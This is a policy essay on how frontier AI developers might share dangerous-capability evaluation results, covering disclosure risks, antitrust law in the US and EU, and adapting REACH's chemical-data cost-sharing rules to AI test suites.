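A developer that tells competitors about a dangerous ability also tells them something about its next product. General and specialised abilities tend to rise together, so a rival that sees a high hacking score for an unreleased model can guess that the model is strong in other areas. A rival that is behind may then hurry its own release and cut its testing short, while one that is ahead may feel less pressure to improve its product or lower its price.

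Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, discusses facts that companies regard as commercially sensitive, including a model's expected capability, the computing power used to train it, and the dates when training starts and ends. Competitors can use these to estimate performance, costs and release dates, and may change their own plans to release first. He thinks the public benefit of disclosure can still outweigh the commercial harm, depending on the information.

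The date of a test can also reveal that a launch is near. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model soon afterwards. A competitor that heard about the test would have known that a launch was probably coming. The cost of each run would also have been informative, since a model that does the same job for $168 instead of $429 is likely to attract customers.

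Transcripts record what a model did step by step, so they contain much more information than scores. A rival can use them to study how the model plans and uses tools, or to train its own model. An attacker may find a working attack in them. On Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. Transcripts of those runs would contain attack routes that the designers had not planned, against a network that used many recommended defences.

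Elicitation methods are sensitive for both commercial and security reasons. A prompt or training method that brings out more of a model's hacking ability may also improve its ordinary programming, so a competitor would want to copy it. An attacker could use the same method on a stolen model or one that anyone can download.

A company can give useful warning without any of this. Before it released Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the higher of two danger levels in its safety framework. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High". Competitors could infer that Astra was much better at hacking than those models, but they did not learn its scores or how OpenAI had obtained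 them.

### Withheld methods in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. According to the companies' joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

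The companies published enough for defenders to act. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which resists attacks by quantum computers, and the companies urged everyone to adopt those standards. They did not name the weak algorithms, and they restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries.

The timing matters to competitors as well as attackers, because it would show when each company's models became capable of such work. Even the short announcement helps attackers a little, since they now know there is something to find. But a warning without that hint would not have persuaded many organisations to replace their cryptography early.

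In July, about four months earlier, Anthropic had been much more open. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks in detail. One weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk, and other researchers could check and build on the work.

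A law requiring developers to send competitors their full results would have treated these two cases alike and given the December methods to every developer in the scheme, including some with weaker security. A rule allowing developers to withhold anything dangerous would have protected the methods, but a developer could also use it to hide an embarrassing result, so someone independent would have to check the reasons for withholding.

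Secrecy also works only for a limited time. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, and they point out in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Withholding the methods gives defenders time, which is useful only if they start to replace the weak systems.

### Four ways to disclose results

A law could require developers to exchange full results, exchange only pass-or-fail results, or report to a trustee or a regulator.

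| Design | What competitors receive | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exchange | Scores, transcripts and methods | They can check each other's work | Trade secrets and working attacks reach every member |
| Pass or fail | Whether a model crossed an agreed threshold | Little can leak | Nobody sees near misses or weak elicitation |
| Trustee | Warnings and combined findings | One independent body can compare all the models | Members may guess whose model a warning concerns |
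| Regulator | Nothing, unless the regulator passes it on | The regulator may be able to order changes | Developers may miss warnings about their own models |

Full exchange, including transcripts, is the best way to find mistakes. A competitor's specialists have the skill and the incentive to check thoroughly, and may notice that a model failed a task because its tools were broken or that the tester gave up too soon. The same skill lets them use any commercial secrets they find, and each additional company that stores the transcripts gives attackers another place to steal them from.

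A pass or fail reveals far less, but it can mislead. If the threshold is 50%, a model that scores 49% passes along with one that scores 2%. Competitors and the public would want to know that the 49% model may cross the threshold after a small improvement. Extra thresholds would help, but each one reveals more to rivals about the model's exact performance. The result also means little unless everyone uses the same test and puts similar effort into elicitation.

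A trustee can look at each company's details and pass on only what the others need. METR did something similar early in 2026, when it assessed models from four competitors. Combined results protect companies less in a small group. If a trustee reports that one of two models failed, each company knows whose it was. If one of five failed, the other four companies may still guess whose it was from rumours about who is about to launch.

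*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes a proposal by Alaga and Schuett that would give a trustee a larger role, as a "mutual auditor". Every developer would contract with the same auditor, who would test all their frontier models. If one model failed, the auditor would tell the other developers, and all of them would pause certain research and development. Developers could adopt the common auditor and the warnings without agreeing to the pause.

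A regulator can respond more forcefully to worrying results than a trustee can, if the law lets it block a release or demand better safeguards. It may also have access to classified information about threats. But a regulator that keeps the results to itself leaves other developers unaware of a danger their own models may share. Governments are also interested in attack methods for espionage, so developers and foreign governments may not trust a national regulator to use the results only for safety.

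Combining these designs looks better than using any one of them. Developers could send full results to a regulator and let a trustee run the common tests. Competitors would receive a warning when a model crossed a threshold, with enough detail to check their own models for the same ability. They would not receive scores, transcripts or prompts. For a discovery like the one in cryptography, even the warning might have to wait until defenders had been told.

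### Competition law in the United States

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output regardless of any benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Federal agencies, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue.

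Felstead doubts that genuine safety cooperation breaks this law, and thinks courts would probably uphold most of it, including tests of each other's models and exchanges of incident reports. The risk is that if companies exchange release dates or pricing plans along with safety findings, they may compete less hard even without agreeing to. He also argues that legal uncertainty can deter a company from cooperating at all, since even winning a lawsuit is expensive.

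The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. Its definition of a joint venture covers testing and the exchange of research information. Courts must judge such ventures under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the authorities can limit damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. Felstead expects the Act to cover developers that jointly design tests or exchange technical benchmarks. The Act excludes agreements to divide a market, as well as exchanges about costs, sales or prices that the venture does not reasonably need.

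Companies can also ask the Department of Justice in advance how it would respond to a plan. They have less general guidance than they used to, because the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The FTC acknowledged that this "left the industry without guidance in this important area". In February 2026 the two agencies asked for comments on possible new guidelines, with a deadline of 24 April, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

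The old guidelines would not have helped frontier developers much. They protected research collaborations if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. A pool that included most of the leading AI companies would leave too few outside it to qualify.

*Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, proposes a more useful test. It would presume an exchange lawful if the information is routine rather than strategic, old rather than current, and combined across companies rather than specific to one. A shared threat model or an old set of biology questions would do well. A score for one company's unreleased model would do badly because it is strategic, current and specific to that company. Sharing the score could still be lawful, but the companies would have to justify it.

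The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a precedent for a clearer rule. It exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats for defensive purposes. The law firm Pillsbury notes that even before the Act, federal agencies had indicated that such exchanges were unlikely to raise concerns. Felstead supports a draft bill by the Law Reform Institute that would create a similar exemption for information about risks from frontier models. The Competitive Enterprise Institute has asked the agencies to protect AI safety and security collaborations in their new guidelines.

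A trustee reduces the legal risk but does not remove it. Belfield argues that companies can ease competition concerns by sharing information through a third party or a government process. Yet the Department of Justice sued Agri Stats, which collected data from meat processors and sent reports back to them. The department alleged that the reports let the processors raise prices and reduce output, according to the American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*. The case ended in a settlement. A trustee for AI evaluations would be safer if it sent companies warnings about dangerous capabilities but withheld release dates, costs and individual scores.

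### Exchanging results and agreeing to slow down

Much of the recent antitrust argument about AI concerns cooperation to slow development rather than to share evaluations. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had written that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers.

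Officials were sceptical when AI companies asked for an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and an exemption at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

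Courts normally condemn outright any agreement to limit output, which includes an agreement to slow down but not one to build a common test. The distinction is less clear if a bad result obliges other companies to act. Under the mutual auditor's contracts, one company's failed test would stop work at its competitors, and Felstead thinks a court might treat this as a coordinated limit on output. An independent auditor and objective tests would strengthen the companies' defence but would not guarantee its success.

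This is a good reason to keep the exchange of results separate from any agreement on how to respond to them. Each company could receive a warning and decide for itself whether to delay a release. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. The case for a waiver is much weaker for shared tests than for a coordinated pause.

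### Competition law in the European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and coordinated conduct that restrict competition. Exchanging information can break this rule even if companies never agree on prices or output. If a developer tells its rivals when it will release a model, for example, they become less uncertain about its plans and can adjust their own.

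Article 101 also allows cooperation that restricts competition if the cooperation brings real improvements, consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary, and enough competition remains. A shared hacking test could plausibly meet these conditions, since it avoids duplicate work and leaves the companies free to compete on their products. The companies would find it harder to argue that they needed to see each other's raw scores.

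A 2023 EU regulation exempts many joint research agreements in advance. The European Commission says, in a passage that Felstead quotes, that such cooperation is most likely to bring progress if companies contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities". That fits a pool in which one developer knows biology and another knows computer security. However, the exemption generally covers competitors only if their combined market share is 25% or less, which a pool of the leading developers would probably exceed. They would then have to show that their arrangement met the four conditions.

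A legal duty to share would settle most of these questions in both the US and Europe. Felstead notes that developers would not violate US antitrust law by pausing because a law required it. The same reasoning should protect exchanges of information that a law requires, but not anything more that companies choose to share. REACH requires registrants to share toxicity studies but forbids them to exchange sales figures. An AI law could similarly require developers to share warnings about dangerous abilities but forbid them to exchange information about release plans.

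## Whether REACH's rules would stop free-riding among AI developers

A legal duty to share would protect developers from antitrust suits, but each could still hope that another would pay for the tests. REACH addresses this problem with a set of linked rules, but hardly anyone has asked whether they would suit AI. The closest published proposal is a blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (2020), whose author described it as a "thought experiment". The post suggested that companies register certain AI systems, test them by agreed protocols and share the costs, as chemical companies did in their SIEFs.

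The post dealt with narrow applications such as facial recognition and self-driving vehicles, and much of it was about training data. It included the caveat that few AI systems might have similar enough data requirements to make sharing worthwhile. *AI Model Registries* (2024) lists ECHA's introduction to REACH among its references. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply REACH's data-sharing rules to dangerous-capability evaluations, so the comparison that follows is original analysis, and its worked examples are invented.

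### What a developer gains by waiting

Five or six frontier developers should bargain more easily than the members of a large SIEF did, because each will need the others again when the next test is due.

The cost of a test is also small for companies of this size. If a suite of hacking and biology tests cost $6 million to build, and the five developers who needed it split the cost equally, each would pay $1.2 million. That is less than one day's revenue even for a company just above the RAISE Act's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, which takes in about $1.4 million a day.

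Developers have stronger reasons to wait than the price. The company with the most capable model needs each new test first, while a competitor six months behind can wait until the leader has built the test and perhaps published it. The costs even out if a different company leads each year, but a company that stays ahead pays for every new test and the others use them later.

A hard test can also delay the launch of the developer that funds it. Suppose a developer sees a one-in-five chance that a new test will reveal a dangerous ability, and expects it would then need 60 days to add safeguards before release. If the model would earn $10 million a day, the expected loss of sales is $120 million. Adding the $6 million for building the test brings the total to $126 million.

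Splitting the building cost among five developers reduces that total to $121.2 million, a saving of about 4%. A saving that small is unlikely to lead a developer to run a test it would otherwise skip.

The delay hurts a developer more if competitors skip the test, because they can release their models in the meantime. An article in Lawfare argues that the first company to sell a very capable model may gain market share and easier access to capital, which gives developers a reason to underinvest in safety. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, gives two examples: Anthropic abandoned a safety guarantee for new models, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI cut the time it spent on pre-release testing.

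Chemical companies have the opposite incentive, because toxicity studies help them obtain the right to sell. A study that finds a substance harmful still counts towards its registration, though restrictions may follow. Cost-sharing under REACH therefore makes studies cheaper for companies that need them anyway, whereas a voluntary AI test may only delay its developer.

Cost-sharing would therefore do little unless the evaluation were compulsory. If every developer had to run the test, none could avoid a delay by skipping it, and a competitor with an equally dangerous model would face the same delay. The developers would then have a reason to share the test's cost, as chemical companies do.

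### No release without a test

REACH's ban on selling without data is therefore the rule most worth copying. An AI version would bar a developer from releasing a model until it had run the required evaluations and reported the results. It should also cover use of the model inside the company, as REACH covers manufacture as well as sale.

Lawmakers would have to decide whether a developer must pass the test or only run it. REACH registration requires companies to submit the data, whatever the results. The MONITOR Act's approval rule would go further. So would the SAFE AI Act, which would require models to meet government safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, so a test suite that stays useful for one year would have expired before the duty began.

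A duty to test and report is easier to write because nobody has to agree on a passing score first. It also gives developers less reason to train a model to hide an ability. Its weakness is that someone else has to act on a bad result. Carpenter (2024) argues in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the stricter approach, in which the government makes a licence depend on a minimum set of experiments, fits the risks of frontier AI badly if lawmakers apply it simplistically. One reason to agree is that a model that passes a test may become dangerous months later, when someone gives it better tools.

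New York has adopted a condition similar to REACH's, but it requires a payment and a filing instead of test data. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and "paying the required share" of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, so it is closer to a REACH pre-registration than to a dossier.

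The Act also makes large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before or when they release a new model. But each developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the fine for failing to publish is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Exclusion from the market would be a far stronger sanction, since a developer earning $10 million a day from a model would cover the maximum first fine in under three hours.

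How well even a strict ban works depends on how clearly the law describes the data it requires. ClientEarth's *No data, no market* (2023) argues that the principle never became a reality under REACH, partly because the information requirements were vague and did not cover all substances. ClientEarth is an environmental campaign group, but ECHA's own checks have also found many incomplete dossiers. An AI law that required only "appropriate" evaluations would risk the same problem.

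### Who belongs and who builds the test

Compulsory membership would be much easier to arrange for AI than it was for chemicals. A law could identify the developers who must join by the computing power they use for training. New York's AI law identifies developers this way, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

However, compulsory membership alone would not stop free-riding. HSENI told chemical companies that they could not opt out of a SIEF but could decide how active to be in it. An AI law would also have to require members to test and to pay.

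ECHA's power to name a tester after 90 days would also work for AI, though with a shorter deadline. If a test suite is useful for a year, a 90-day dispute over who should build it takes up a quarter of that time.

An authority would do better to name an independent evaluator to do the testing, and bill the developers, than to name one of the developers. When ECHA names a chemical company, the company usually hires a laboratory, which follows an established test guideline and has little freedom to make the study easier. An AI developer that builds a test decides how difficult to make it, even though its own model has to take it.

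Gruetzemacher and colleagues also warn of a race to the bottom if developers choose their own evaluators. Their consortium could assign several organisations to each frontier model according to their strengths, so that one team might catch what another missed.

### Equal shares and size bands

REACH's default of equal shares would work well enough among the largest developers. Suppose the five have annual revenues of $40 billion, $30 billion, $20 billion, $8 billion and $2 billion, and split a $6 million bill. An equal share of $1.2 million is only 0.06% of the smallest company's revenue. If they split the bill by revenue, the largest would pay $2.4 million and the smallest $120,000, which is arguably fairer but hardly worth a long negotiation. The default fails when a small company joins. For a start-up with $20 million in revenue, a sixth of the bill would be $1 million, or 5% of its annual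 revenue.

REACH's tonnage bands determine what data a company must provide and most of what it pays. No single measure of an AI developer is a good basis for deciding both.

| Measure | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer knows it before release | Developers learn to get more ability from the same compute |
| Revenue | It reflects ability to pay | A small company can train a dangerous model |
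| Capability | It is closest to the actual risk | The developer must test the model to find its band, and gains from a low score |

Several laws and proposals already use size to decide which AI developers to regulate or how heavily. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. The original FRONTIER Act tiered duties by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). New York uses compute to identify frontier developers and revenue to decide which of them have the heavier duties.

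A shared scheme could similarly use compute and a cheap general benchmark to decide which tests a model needs, and revenue to decide how much its developer pays. The compute threshold should rise with the frontier, because ordinary models soon exceed any fixed number of operations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest a moving threshold of this kind. Models at the scale of an earlier frontier would go through tests that evaluators had already proven, while the newest models would also undergo open-ended testing for unexpected abilities.

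The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes a charge that depends partly on test results. The government would cap the total compute available for frontier training and let developers trade permits to use it. A developer with weak safeguards would need more permits for the same training run. This would reward safety work, which neither equal shares nor revenue shares do. Developers would also gain more from a reassuring result, so the scheme would be safe only if the evaluators were independent.

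### A test suite that lasts a year

The reimbursement rule needs the largest change. Suppose five developers pay $1.2 million each for the $6 million suite and expect it to remain useful for 12 months. A sixth developer joins after six months and pays a sixth of the remaining value, which is $6 million × ½ ÷ 6, or $0.5 million. The five earlier members split this payment, so each gets back $0.1 million and has paid $1.1 million in total.

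If *n* developers have paid *C* for a suite with a useful life of *L* months, a developer that joins after *t* months pays *C*(1 − *t*/*L*)/(*n* + 1). Each earlier member gets back 1/*n* of that payment.

REACH makes no such reduction for age. A newcomer normally owes a full share, in this case $1 million, whether it arrives after six months or 11 years. If it arrives after 12 years, it owes nothing for the data.

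| Sixth developer joins after | Payment adjusted for time | Refund to each of the five | Payment under REACH's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 3 months | $750,000 | $150,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 6 months | $500,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 9 months | $250,000 | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 12 months | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

A full share makes sense for a rodent study that regulators will still accept in ten years. For the test suite, a newcomer would pay $1 million in month 13 for tests that every frontier model can already solve. Under the adjusted formula, the newcomer pays the same monthly rate as everyone else, about $83,000 in this example, from the day it joins.

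But the adjusted formula also rewards waiting, because developers need a test when they have a new model, not evenly through the year. If the sixth developer joins after 11 months, when its only model is ready to test, it pays about $83,000. A founding member that tested its only model in the first month ends up paying about $1.18 million for the same service, and also took the risk that the suite would turn out badly.

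A large developer would not postpone a launch to save $1 million, but it might well postpone joining until it had a model ready. If every developer did that, nobody would pay for the suite in advance. The law could prevent this by charging every covered developer from the day the suite exists, whether or not it has a model to test. Only a company that crossed the size threshold during the year would then get the discount.

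Developers could instead pay for each model they test. If the developers tested 12 models between them in the year, each test would cost $0.5 million. This is fair to companies that release few models, but it discourages developers from testing early versions, when a warning would be most useful.

Protection would end once the suite could no longer distinguish between the best models. Its owners could then publish the parts that would not help an attacker. Companies a year or more behind the frontier could use those parts for free, and the tests might still be hard enough for their models. The rules would deliberately allow this free-riding, as REACH does for chemical companies after 12 years. It would do little harm because the members would already have had the use they paid for.

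### Access and disputes

Each model needs its own result, so the AI equivalent of a letter of access would usually be a right to run the shared test.

The law would also have to make that right worth paying for, since developers could otherwise copy a leaked set of tasks. REACH does not let a company rely on published findings without permission. Similarly, an AI law could accept test results only if the developer had paid for the suite and an approved evaluator had run it. A developer could still practise on leaked tasks in private, which might spoil the test, but this would not count towards its legal duty.

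A dispute body would be useful, but ECHA's procedure is too slow for AI. Tecnofluid won its appeal more than two years after the 2018 deadline, by which time two annual test suites would have expired. The American pesticide rule would work better because a newcomer could take the test immediately by paying a deposit, perhaps an equal share, and an arbitrator would settle the price later.

Under the European Commission's 2016 regulation, ECHA considers in a dispute whether each side has followed the rules on itemised costs and fair shares, so a data owner that hides its costs weakens its own case. The body could usefully adopt this rule. But a company with a launch at stake would probably care far less about price than about whether the evaluator had set up the test correctly or misread the result. The arbitrators would therefore need to understand AI evaluations at least as well as they understand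 accounts.

### Open-weight and foreign developers

Some developers would remain outside any national scheme. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, so a large foreign company that sells there has the same duties as an American one. A foreign company with less than $500 million in revenue would avoid the heavier duties and the levy, but New York also counts affiliates' revenue, which makes it harder for a large group to avoid them by using a small subsidiary.

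Open-weight models are harder to control. A developer abroad that releases a model for free has no sales to lose, so the threat of exclusion from the market gives it little reason to comply. Once the model is online, no authority can take back the copies.

When a substance's manufacturer is outside the EU, REACH requires the importer to register it. An AI law could similarly require the first cloud company that offers an untested open-weight model to have it tested. This is the one case in which REACH's right to refer to a result would apply almost unchanged, since every cloud company offers the same model. If the first company paid $1 million towards the suite and $50,000 for the run, and nine others later relied on the result and shared the cost equally, each of the ten would pay $105,000.

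This would stop cloud companies from free-riding on each other, but it would not affect people who run the model on their own computers, as an attacker probably would.

Outsiders also gain when members have to delay. If a test held up the leading developer for 60 days, its three-month lead over a foreign competitor would shrink to one month. This disadvantage of acting alone gives members a reason to lobby for easier tests. But the delay occurs only when a test finds something, and a country might reasonably accept a shorter lead to avoid releasing a model that helps people attack its hospitals.

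### A levy, a shared evaluator or voluntary exchange

A levy would avoid most of the bargaining. The government would charge developers according to size and pay for tests with the money, so companies would not have to value old studies, calculate refunds or sell each other access. If the levy were annual, they would also gain nothing by joining late.

New York's levy, which large frontier developers will pay in pro rata shares, is a small precedent. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither earlier versions of the bill nor California's law had such a charge. The levy will fund the regulator, but lawmakers could fund test suites the same way.

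Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a larger fund in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million and compare it with the average audit fees of the largest listed American companies. A single contribution at the bottom of that range would more than pay for the $6 million suite. However, the fund would start with voluntary contributions through the Frontier Model Forum, so a developer could refuse to pay. A levy set by law would prevent that.

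The main weakness of a public levy is that officials have to decide which tests to buy, and they could choose outdated ones. A new government could also cut the budget. Companies would have less reason to contribute their own expertise, which many tests need.

A shared independent evaluator addresses a different problem, which is who chooses the tester. In Koivula and Tlaie's plan, the fund selects and pays the assessors, so that none depends on the company it examines. They cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and ignored signs of fraud. As a more encouraging precedent, they describe how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect boilers after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865. That association became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies.

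An evaluator of this kind could serve a voluntary or a compulsory scheme. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of its scheme, including the mutual auditor, that range from a voluntary pause under public pressure to a legal duty to evaluate and pause. Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, has announced an agreement with the American government's AI safety institute under which developers of any size could test a model once and share the results with institutes in several countries.

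However, one evaluator's mistakes would affect every model, and few organisations have the skill to replace it. Koivula and Tlaie would rotate assessors after a set period to keep them from growing too close to a company. Gruetzemacher and colleagues considered hiding the evaluators' identities from developers but doubted this was realistic, because the people involved know each other. They also suggest that the consortium set the price of each kind of evaluation, so that evaluators do not all choose the same specialism.

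American policy is moving towards separate auditors. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline is one of several under the administration's nonbinding accord with developers (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Each company will apparently choose and pay its own auditor, an arrangement Koivula and Tlaie warn against. Six auditors may also build six similar tests.

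Voluntary exchange is the quickest of the three alternatives, and members of the Frontier Model Forum already use it to share warnings. Felstead adds that developers could share computing power, which would let smaller laboratories test more thoroughly. But a voluntary scheme cannot make a company take part if it expects a bad result. Thomas pointed out in April 2026 that xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Forum.

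These alternatives can be combined. Voluntary exchange suits warnings, which take little effort to give. For expensive tests, a levy combined with an evaluator that the developers do not choose would prevent free-riding better than REACH's negotiated cost-sharing, and with far less paperwork. REACH needed negotiation because thousands of companies already owned thousands of different studies. Developers do own some evaluations, but most of the tests they will need next year do not exist yet, so there are no existing owners to compensate for them.

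### Capture, weak tests and small entrants

The first objection is that the largest developers would control any scheme they paid for. Thomas proposes that Congress create a compulsory industry body like FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, but developers could more easily control an AI body, which might have only a dozen members, each with a board seat and great political influence.

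Thomas replies that companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal body would make them do more of it in public. He would add independent directors, whistleblower protections and a supervising agency with the final say. He also points out that regulators have reformed such bodies before. After a scandal in 1994 over price quotes on the Nasdaq exchange, the Securities and Exchange Commission required more diverse boards, with seats for the public.

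The reply is only partly convincing, because companies that sit on a board can still lobby. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. He judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. This is one journalist's reading, but it concerns a developer that has long asked for regulation. An AI scheme should therefore not give developers a majority on any body that chooses tests.

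The second objection is that developers would choose easy tests. Every member saves time and money if the shared test finds nothing, just as every registrant saves money if a dossier omits an expensive study. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that the government, not AI companies, must set the safety standards, and that audits must be compulsory and independent. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, the coalition argues that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow.

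Rivalry would offset some of this. A developer that is behind has a reason to support a hard test that only the leader's model would fail. But if it expects to have a similar model in six months, it will soon face the same test, so its support may not last.

Thomas would let his industry body make minor changes, such as updates to benchmarks, immediately, though the agency could suspend them later. Tests that stop being useful within a year need fast updates, but the same power would let the industry weaken a test just before a launch. A simple safeguard would be to let changes that make a test harder take effect immediately and require advance approval for changes that make it easier.

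The third objection is that a compulsory scheme would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Under REACH, small companies often blamed the cost of registration when they withdrew a substance. Thomas thinks this risk is smaller for AI, because a company that can afford billions of dollars of computing power can also afford to comply. That is true of a company that trains a frontier model from scratch, but a start-up that adapts somebody else's model may spend very little on computing and still have to prove that its changes have not made the model dangerous.

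Revenue-based charges would remove most of the direct cost for small developers. If the start-up with $20 million in revenue joined the five developers above, whose revenues total $100 billion, its share of the $6 million suite would be about $1,200. Delays would be harder to remove. A large developer with several models on sale can wait a month for an evaluator, but a start-up with one product may run out of money. The scheme would need a fixed time limit for each evaluation and enough evaluators to meet it.
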